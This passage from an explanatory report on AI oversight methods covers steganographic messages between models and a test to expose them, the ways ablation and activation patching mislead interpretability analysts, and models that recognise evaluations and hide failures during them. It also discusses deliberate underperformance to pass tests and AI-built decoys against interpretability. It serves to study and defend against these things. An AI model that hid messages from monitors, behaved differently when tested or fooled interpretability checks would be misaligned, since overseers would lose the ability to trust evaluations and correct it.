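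By contrast, when a single letter of the phrase was changed, Gemini returned the edited phrase in only 4 of 58 cases and the original in 44. It may have been correcting what looked like spelling mistakes. In one example, it changed "meeia" back to "media", but in another it accepted a change from "care" to "case". An evaluator who had tried only small edits might have concluded that the receiver was ignoring the hidden content. Because the receiver can correct small changes, the evaluator should also try changes too large for it to correct.

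These edits require knowledge of the code. Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not, though it does require access to the receiver. The overseer gives the same text to the receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code, and measures how much the text helps each with some task. The difference is the steganographic gap:

gap = (receiver's improvement) − (trusted model's improvement)

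The gap divided by the receiver's improvement is the share of the useful information that only the receiver can use. The test depends on the text's effects and needs no distribution of ordinary text, so it can in principle expose even a perfectly secure method.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a series of coin flips while reasoning in private code words. Its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a version trained without code words by only about 4. The normalised gap, which is the difference between the two gains divided by the model's own gain, was 0.92. A version that knew some of the code words gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. In a related experiment, giving the trusted model more time to think also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

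The researchers also used the gap to improve rewording. They trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for narrowing the gap and penalising it for changing the receiver's answers. This nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the hidden content usable to the trusted model. An overseer might prefer this to aggressive rewording, which would destroy the content rather than expose it.

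The test can still miss a message if the hidden content is useless for the task the overseer chooses, or if the receiver acts on it only after the test ends. A trusted model that is less capable than the receiver can also produce a gap when nothing is hidden. Using several trusted models helps to distinguish this gap from one caused by a hidden message. It also makes it harder for a receiver to pass the test by deliberately performing badly, because the receiver has to match the trusted model's improvement without knowing which model the overseer is using.

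A text can carry a troubling influence even when the gap is zero. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality and more positive ones for those of another, without naming the nationality. Decisions based on these summaries matched the biased labels about 88% of the time, whether the trained model or an untrained one made the decisions. Both models could read the tone equally well, so the researchers found no positive gap, even though nationality was affecting the decisions. An overseer could test for that influence by changing the nationality on the application and comparing the decisions.

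## Language-model components that offset one another

An analyst who can look inside a model can remove one component (an ablation) and see how the output changes. If the output hardly changes, analysts usually infer that the component hardly matters. This inference is often wrong for ordinary language models, even though nobody designed them to mislead a test.

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and neurons, which work on one word at a time. All of these components add their outputs to a running total. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. Because the total is a sum, an analyst can calculate each component's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to a given logit.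 Ablation, which removes a component, measures its total effect, which also includes the effects of any changes the removal causes in later components.

### What a removal measures

Suppose component A adds 5 to the logit of the right answer. A later component, B, responds to A's output by subtracting 3. Everything else adds 1, so the logit is 1 + 5 − 3 = 3. When the analyst removes A, B no longer subtracts 3, and the logit falls to 1. The measured drop is 2, although A was adding 5.

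The figure of 2 correctly measures how much the model would lose without A, but it understates A's contribution. If B subtracted 5 instead of 3, removing A would not change the logit at all. The network would then have the structure of the three-variable example, with A as X1, B as X2 and the logit as X3. The same remedy works here. If the analyst removes A while holding B at its usual −3, the logit falls from 3 to −2, which shows A's full contribution of 5.

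Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a nearly complete cancellation of this kind in Pythia-410M, a small open model with 410 million parameters. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and measured the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When they removed attention heads that together contributed 0.80 to the margin, the margin rose by 0.07. Later heads had offset the removal. When they repeated it with those later heads held at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.73. An analyst who tried only the first removal would have concluded that the removed heads were useless or slightly harmful.

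### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Hydra Effect*, after the mythical creature that grows new heads. They ablated one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For most prompts and layers, this lowered the logit of the leading answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least that large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more after the removal, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

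McGrath and colleagues distinguish these responses with two toy models in which removing an earlier component doesn't change the output. In the first, a later component subtracts exactly what the earlier one adds, so the output is always zero. In the second, a backup acts only when the earlier component is missing, so the output always keeps its full value.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They found this compensation, known as self-repair, across model families and sizes. But it varied so much from one word to the next that they thought a single explanation unlikely. Sometimes a model did better without a head that had been contributing to the right answer.

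Perhaps 30% of the repair required no response from any component. Before computing the logits, a model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so what remains has a larger effect on the logits. Another part of the repair came from neurons that had opposed the head's effect and did so less once the head was removed. A few neurons did much of this for any one word, but different words involved different neurons. For the head examined most closely, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the words.

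### A scale for the strength of a signal

Removing a component tests only two states, with and without it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead varied the strength of a component's signal in steps. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, pairing each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

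Suppose a neuron's activation is a on the statement the model is reading and a′ on its partner. The researchers set the activation to

(a + a′) / 2 + λ × (a − a′) / 2

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between its normal values on the two paired statements, so it carries no information about which one the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has its normal value for the other statement, so it indicates the wrong one. If the neuron's normal activation is 10 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, these three settings give activations of 10, 7 and 4 when the model reads the true statement.

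A conventional ablation also corresponds to some value of λ, but the analyst does not choose that value. Setting the example neuron to zero gives λ = −2.33 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and λ = +2.33 on the false one, which more than doubles it.

Many analysts replace the activation with its average over many statements. This is close to neutral on average, but when the two activations in a pair are nearly equal, even a small distance from their midpoint produces a large λ. Ahmad and colleagues found absolute values of λ as high as 5.1. A third method uses the activation from another prompt. If that prompt comes from the same true/false task, the replacement leaves the signal unchanged about half the time and reverses it the other half. This uncontrolled variation in the size of the intervention might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but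 the 2026 experiments did not cover ordinary text.

### The law and what a negative slope means

The researchers then measured how much each later neuron contributed to the verdict at each setting. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, at the same signal strength, and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. This is activation patching, which can also suggest a mechanism that the model does not use. A positive contribution E means that the neuron supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They propose that

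E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, "own" is the neuron's contribution when the earlier signal is neutral, based on information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes with the earlier signal. A neuron with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

In the normal model λ is +1, so the second term is γ. A counterweight with γ = −3 therefore subtracts 3 before anyone intervenes. Setting the signal to neutral removes that term, so the neuron's contribution rises by 3. An ablation study records this rise as compensation, although nothing has switched on.

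A neuron with a negative slope can still support the verdict overall. One counterweight in the Mistral model, part of an attention head, contributes +0.30 on its own and has a slope of −0.08, so it normally adds about 0.22 to the margin. It would add more if the earlier signal were weaker.

The next table shows why intermediate settings help. The first component is B from the worked example, with own = 0 and γ = −3. The second has the same slope but own = +3. The third is a real backup that contributes nothing until A's signal is nearly gone and then contributes 3.

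| Setting of A (λ) | A | Counterweight B | Counterweight that looks dormant | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | +5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | +2.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| −½ | −2.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +3 |
| −1 (reversed) | −5 | +3 | +6 | +3 |

All three rise by 3 when A goes from normal to neutral, so they offset the same amount of A's contribution. An analyst who also measured them in the normal model could tell B from the others. But the last two match each other in both the normal and neutral states, so the analyst could distinguish them only at the other settings. The component that looks dormant receives two influences, one from A and one from elsewhere, that cancel in the normal model.

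### Results in four models

The study used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each was tested on between 478 and 598 pairs of statements, all of which it judged correctly without intervention. The researchers first looked for the core, meaning the neurons that account for most of the verdict. They found one such neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Reversing the core removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's total margin. If the response is roughly linear, setting the core to neutral would remove about half as much.

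They then tested 81 later directions. A direction is a fixed pattern that the network adds to its running total in varying amounts. Two-thirds of the 81 were single neurons, and nearly all the others were parts of attention heads. The last column of the table covers one counterweight per model, adding its contributions on true and false statements.

| Model | Margin lost when the core is reversed | Directions that follow the law | Of these, counterweights | R² on held-out settings | One counterweight at λ = +1, −1 and −7 |
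|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0.91 | −0.10, +0.04, +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14 | 0.80 | −2.1, +1.1, +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9 | 0.90 | −5.7, −1.0, +8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11 | 0.65 | −1.5, +0.07, +3.2 |

Of the 81 directions, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. "Followed the law" means that the slope was reliably different from zero, which is a weaker claim than that the response was a straight line. The researchers selected the directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere in the models.

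To test the shape of the response, they fitted each line at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½. The lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variation in the new results (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but it doesn't show whether the response is straight or gently curved, because the new settings lie between the fitted ones. Joining the measured points on either side predicted the new results with about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error.

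The Qwen neuron's swing from −5.7 to +8.7 is the most striking result, but the upper value occurs only at λ = −7, far outside the range of activations that real statements produce. When the core is reversed without being amplified, the neuron still opposes the verdict slightly. The fitted line predicts about +12.7 at λ = −7, so the response has levelled off by that point. The researchers claim the law only for λ between −1 and +1.

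The counterweights also hide much more in Gemma than in Llama. When the core is reversed, the Gemma neuron in the table makes up for 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. The Llama neuron's contribution changes by only about 0.14, compared with a total margin of 7.78. All 18 Llama directions that follow the law are counterweights, but they are so weak that ablation would give nearly the right answer.

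In the worked example, B's whole contribution depends on A, but in the real models the core accounted for a median of 39% of a direction's normal contribution, among the directions where the researchers could estimate the share. Neutralising the core therefore removes only part of a typical counterweight's opposition. Some of the rest may depend on other components. When the researchers set both of Gemma's core neurons to λ = −3, ten of twelve opposing directions came to support the verdict, compared with three when they set only one.

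In the three models that the researchers checked, rescaling of the running total accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron they examined. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because reversing a signal does not necessarily shrink the total the way deleting a component does.

The model's fixed weights partly predict the slopes. The researchers compared the pattern that a core neuron adds to the running total with the pattern that each later direction responds to. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. An analyst could use this to list likely counterweights before removing anything, but would still have to intervene to tell them from relays, because the match does not show whether a slope is positive or negative.

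### Counterweights or dormant backups

The drink-giving sentences provide a second test, because earlier researchers had mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete them. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin, normally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

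On this account, the backups are dormant until the main heads fail, so Gong and colleagues search for heads whose removal has a larger effect once the main heads are gone. Their method separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. They also prove that measuring single components in an intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

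Ahmad and colleagues applied their scale to the same model, using two of the three main heads as the core. Of the ten later heads that the core could influence, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had labelled five of them backups. A head already known to suppress whichever name the model is about to predict had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

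The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A component like the second one in the table of examples, with own = +3 and γ = −3, would look dormant to Gong and colleagues, and their method would find it because its effect grows from 0 to 3. It would miss B, whose effect shrinks from −3 to 0. Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. That shows the backups are responsible for the repair, but both a counterweight and a real backup would pass this test. Testing the backups at partial signal strengths is more informative, and the results so far suggest that most of them are counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues accept that there could still be a component that has no connection to the core in the normal model and acts only after a removal.

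Gupta and colleagues measured how much known suppressor heads contribute to the repair. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, they found 0.97 logits of repair. The suppressors accounted for only about a third of this (0.32), all other components for 0.51, and rescaling for most of the rest. But the 0.51 is a net change over many components, some of which may be unidentified counterweights.

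Compensation was weaker in the larger model, which matters to anyone carrying a test over from a small model to a large one. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the suppressors normally reduce the margin by about 25% of its final value, compared with about 5% in the 12-billion-parameter version. When the researchers removed heads worth 0.5 logits, the small model made up for all of the loss, whereas the large one still lost about 0.38 logits.

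Ablation was therefore more accurate in the larger model, though still not reliable. Removing heads with a direct effect of 0.85 from the 12-billion-parameter model caused a loss of 0.58, and holding the responding heads at their normal outputs raised the loss to 1.02. Because 1.02 exceeds the direct effect, some of the responses must have acted through further components. These models are all small by current standards, and the trend covers one task, so it may not continue in the largest systems.

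### Cancellation without strategy

None of these experiments shows a model trying to mislead an analyst. The offsetting paths are fixed in the weights and operate on every input, whether or not anyone is testing. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in the base versions of their four models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In the base version of Qwen, the neuron from the table went from −4.9 to +7.2. Training coordinates the paths by setting their strengths, but it does so to improve the model's predictions.

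Researchers do not yet know why training produces counterweights. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the running total may serve as a provisional answer, with many layers correcting whatever error remains. A later layer would then offset part of an earlier layer's contribution when that contribution was too large. Gupta and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their suppressor heads. In the smaller Pythia models, the margin rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls. During training, the strength of the suppressors broadly followed the size of this overshoot. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not intervene in training to test the explanation.

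An analyst who finds a counterweight to a safety-relevant component should therefore not take it as a sign of deception. For comparison, the analyst could check how often counterweights of similar strength occur around components unrelated to safety, such as those that copy names. Even an unusually strong counterweight could have an innocent explanation, but it would be a good reason to repeat the test with that counterweight held fixed.

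Graded tests are harder to apply outside simple tasks. The scale requires pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and a signal with two opposite values. True and false statements provide both, but it is less obvious what to pair with a long plan or a piece of code. When a signal has more than two values, a single setting of the core can also correspond to a different dose for each later component. The 2026 study covered only the word that gives the model's verdict, so it does not show whether the law holds while a model writes a longer answer.

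Where no suitable pairs exist, an analyst can compare a component's direct effect with the loss from removing it. If the direct effect is 5 and the loss is 2, something has offset the other 3. The analyst can then look for later components whose contributions changed, and check how much of the difference comes from rescaling. This comparison keeps the analyst from reporting a contribution of 5 as 2, but it cannot distinguish counterweights from backups. It works only for components that act directly on the logits. If a component mainly supplies information to later ones, its direct effect may be near zero, and the comparison would miss its offsetting paths.

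## Activation patching that shows a mechanism the model does not use

Replacing part of an activation can make that part look more important than it is, whereas removing a component can make it look less important because other components offset the loss. If the model's answer changes as the analyst predicted after a replacement, this suggests that the model normally relies on the replaced part, but the intervention may have activated a pathway that the model otherwise never uses. A monitor built on such a result would track a quantity that plays no role in the model's ordinary decisions.

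### How patching works

To find which part of a model supplies the location of the Eiffel Tower, an analyst can run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activation. The analyst then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to carry the information that decides the answer.

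Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give an example from a model that classifies sounds in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They saved one module's output while the model processed the sound of a vacuum cleaner, then inserted it while the model processed the sound of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer.

A whole component usually carries many signals, so analysts often patch a single direction instead. A direction v is a list of numbers, one per neuron, scaled to length 1. The projection p of an activation on v measures how much of that pattern the activation contains. If a is the saved activation and b is the current one, then

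patched activation = b + (p_a − p_b) × v

Patching along a direction v changes only the part of the activation that lies along v. Analysts often find v with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way. The search therefore selects a direction for its effect under intervention, whether or not the model normally uses it.

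### Two coordinates that mislead together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that copies its input to explain the problem. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + h3. The signal travels only through h3, because h1 varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while h2 can affect the output but is always zero.

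Suppose the input is 1 and the analyst patches in values from a run with input 5.

| What the analyst patches | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction midway between h1 and h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The midway direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The projections onto it are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 × 1/√2 = 2 to both h1 and h2. The change in h1 doesn't affect the output, but the change in h2 adds 4 to it. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, even though fully replacing h1 and h2 has no effect. The patch works only because it gives h2 a value that no input would produce.

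### An inactive part or two cancelling parts

The same network can also be described as a cancellation. Let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Since s − d = 2 × h2, the output is s − d + h3. Normally s and d both equal x, so their effects cancel. Patching along v changes s to 5 but leaves d at 1, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this reading, the patch holds one of two opposing paths fixed and varies the other, as an analyst should.

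The toy network gives no reason to prefer either description, and Makelov and colleagues accept that its labels depend on the choice of coordinates. For language models, they consider cancellation the less likely explanation, partly because strong signals seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly. Ahmad and colleagues later found counterweights that make offsetting signals look more common than this suggests, though most offset only part of an effect.

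A better reason is that the misleading direction does not depend on anything the layer has learned. When Makelov and colleagues replaced a layer's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and its effect was even stronger.

### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the drink-giving sentences, in which the model should choose the name that appears only once. The margin between the right and wrong names averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, so a successful patch would make the model choose the wrong name.

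| What they patched | Share of the margin removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in layer 8's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its irrelevant part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of layer 8's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its irrelevant part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

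The direction in the neurons looks meaningful on its own, but it loses most of its effect without the part that cannot influence the output. Patching the whole layer even raises the margin slightly. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to a running total of only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the independent directions among the neurons have no effect.

The direction in the running total passes both checks. For this direction, "irrelevant" means the part that the main name-copying heads do not read. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the running total because every component's output passes through it, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch. They also found misleading directions for facts such as a landmark's location. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not appear to store it.

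Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. They count a result of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the margin can shrink by a large fraction without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin roughly halves but the answer stays the same.

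Makelov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that several components often share a signal, so removing nearly half the margin through one of them is substantial. With an average margin of 3.5, that removal would reduce the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. An analyst who counted changed answers would probably have dismissed this direction, but one who ranked directions by their effect on the margin might have trusted it. The evidence on facts is weaker, because each search used a single pair of facts and only had to find some way of forcing one answer.

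Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the irrelevant part can discredit a good direction. In the copying network, removing it from h3 leaves 20% of the direction's effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Restoring its length, as Makelov and colleagues' software does, brings the output back to 5, but it does the same for the misleading direction, because the network has only one output number and the two directions become identical once their irrelevant parts are gone. The check is more informative in GPT-2, but an analyst should still patch the whole component too.

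### Activations outside the natural range

The value of 2 for h2 is an example of divergence, in which an intervention produces activations that natural inputs do not (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*). Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

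Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem. They also examined three common intervention methods in language models, and all three moved activations further from the natural ones than the natural samples were from each other.

Divergence is often harmless. Later layers may not respond to the change, or may respond only to a number's sign, which the change preserves. But whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being made. If two altered signals cancel before they reach the output, the patch can mislead an analyst about the steps in between without misleading them about the output.

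In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, a positive score means that an input belongs to group A. The two natural A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, and the two B inputs score zero. A common way to make a B input look like an A is to add the difference between the groups' average activations. The two B inputs then score 0.5 and 0.25, but the 0.5 comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on all four natural inputs. An analyst who looked only at the scores would think this confirmed the expected mechanism.

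Activating a silent unit can also change behaviour in situations the analyst has not tested. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a number that represents context. Without the patch, the network never answers C while the context number is below 1. After the same patch as before, it answers A when the number is below 0.75 and C when it is higher, so an analyst who tested only values below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

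Their proposed correction adds a penalty to the search for directions. The penalty grows with the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce. They tested it on simulated data with ten classes, and measured divergence by how far the patched points would have to move to match the natural ones.

| Search method | Divergence | Accuracy after patching |
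|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for changing the answers | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Penalised for distance from natural activations | 0.007 | 99.88% |

Divergence fell by more than three-quarters, but the accuracies were too similar to reveal the problem on their own. The difference in divergence mattered more when the researchers searched on one set of classes and tested on another. Across 30 runs, higher divergence during the search went with lower accuracy on the new classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. A small penalty also reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy.

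The penalty discourages harmless and harmful divergence equally, and a smaller distance does not guarantee that every inactive unit stays inactive. Grant and colleagues therefore also suggest comparing which units are active in patched and natural runs. That comparison would have exposed the problem in their small network, where the activity of a single unit was enough to reveal it.

### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

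Analysts often want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, which takes more than finding one important direction. They can use causal abstraction, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' (2025) framework for treating an algorithm as a simplified description of a network. The analyst looks for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then makes matching interventions on both. The score is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

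The result depends heavily on which maps the analyst allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all information about the input, that for each possible answer every layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. A sufficiently complicated map can then perform the computation that the analyst attributes to the network, by working out the algorithm's answer from the preserved information and choosing an activation that makes the network give that answer.

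Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like the drink-giving ones and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible map, the match reached 100% in untrained language models with random weights. In one model, a flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the match followed the model's performance much more closely.

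The flexible maps had limits. On a task comparing pairs of objects, one of three algorithms never matched much better than chance, probably because the map was still too simple. On the name task, the match was poor when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that a map found this way will work on new inputs.

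Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They argue that a perfect map gives control over the network, at least in principle, and that this is enough to say the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by first judging whether each pair matches should be able to do the same with arrows. A map that works only for the original objects would not explain that ability.

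This seems a reasonable standard for monitoring, because an overseer mainly needs to know what a system will do on untested inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that linear maps may meet it more often, but they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using established linguistic rules to limit which algorithms and maps analysts consider.

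An analyst can apply part of this standard without settling the philosophical question. The analyst should choose the permitted maps before seeing the results, test them on new kinds of input, and repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search succeeds equally well on the copy with random weights, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

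### Accidental and arranged illusions

In these studies, the misleading results came from the analysts' methods. Either a search selected a direction because it changed the answer, or a flexible map supplied computation that the network lacked. The networks were ordinary language models or small examples built to illustrate a point, and nobody had trained them to influence the tests. The results show that patching can mislead by accident, but they provide no evidence that an AI system could make it mislead on purpose.

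A person with access to the weights can do more to mislead an analyst. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers built a circuit into a trained network to fool an interpretability method. To do something similar, an AI system would have to influence its own weights or activations and anticipate how the analyst would search them.

The random-weights control would do little to detect a deliberate illusion. It can expose an accidental illusion because that kind can also appear when the weights are random. A decoy built into the trained weights would be absent from the random copy, just as a real mechanism would, so the analyst might wrongly accept it. To tell a decoy from a real mechanism, the analyst would need to observe the unpatched model on natural inputs for which the proposed mechanism and the alternatives predict different answers.

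## AI models that recognise a test

Watching an unpatched model can also mislead an analyst, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a tight deadline can cause a model to report work it hasn't done. In ordinary use, this happens in 5% of tasks with a tight deadline and never without one. When the model thinks a task is a test, the deadline has no effect. If the model recognises every test, an evaluator who compares runs with and without a deadline will find no failures in either group, however many runs they compare.

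In this example, the deadline has only one path to the failure, so there is no second path to cancel it. Recognising the test switches that path off. Unlike the sender in the three-bit cipher, who needed a fair coin, the model has no opposing effects to balance, and it doesn't need to know how strong its own causal paths are.

A model can hide its failures even if it recognises only some tests. Suppose it fails in 5% of runs with a deadline when it doesn't recognise the test. If it never recognises tests, an evaluator who makes 200 such runs can expect 10 failures, and the chance of seeing none is 0.95^200, or about 0.004%. If it recognises 90% of tests and avoids failing in them, it can fail in only about 20 of the runs. The expected number of failures drops to 1, and the chance of seeing none rises to 0.995^200, or 37%.

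| Share of tests recognised | Expected failures in 200 runs | Chance of seeing none | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.004% | 59 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.6% | 119 |
| 90% | 1 | 37% | 598 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 5,990 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | no number suffices |

After 200 runs without a failure, an evaluator would normally conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5%. That limit is correct for the test, but if the model had a 90% chance of recognising each run as a test, and never failed when it did, the limit for ordinary use is ten times as high, about 15%. If the chance was 99%, the result can't rule out any failure rate in ordinary use, because even a model that failed every time it didn't recognise a test would have a 13% chance of passing all 200 runs.

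### A sample that comes from one setting

Across all of the model's work, in tests and in ordinary use, deadlines and failures are dependent, so faithfulness holds. The problem is that the evaluator's sample contains only tests, and whether the model recognises a test hardly varies among them. Weinberger's augmented models represent the same situation, in which a variable could take another value but never does in the available data.

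As in the drug trial, the choice of cases misleads the overseer. But here no record is missing, so comparing the records with an independent list would reveal nothing. The evaluator needs cases in which the model doesn't think it is being tested.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent. Their software used signals such as speed and steering to recognise the official laboratory test, and ran the emission controls fully only during that test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads, and in 2015 US regulators accused the company of cheating. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the condition into the software,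 but a language model could learn a similar one in training without anyone intending it.

### How researchers measure recognition

Evaluators rarely know what share of their tests a model recognises. The simplest evidence is what the model writes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus reasoned, unprompted, that an information-retrieval task might be a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Other researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and often understood their exact purpose.

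If a model often says that it is being tested, its remarks can undermine the assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Counting how often models remark on being tested is a poor way to compare them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, most of that increase came from more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, rather than from a large change in how it reasoned about tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, has significant awareness that is "not always verbalized".

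Researchers look for unstated awareness with probes, simple classifiers that try to tell from a model's activations whether it is processing a test or an ordinary request. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that every model in the study distinguished the two at some layers. This may not show awareness, because test questions often differ from ordinary requests in length or style, and a probe may pick up that difference even if the model never uses it to conclude that it is being tested.

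Outside evaluators often can't use probes because they see only the model's text. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, therefore argues that evaluators need access to the model's internals.

### Two figures for one model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

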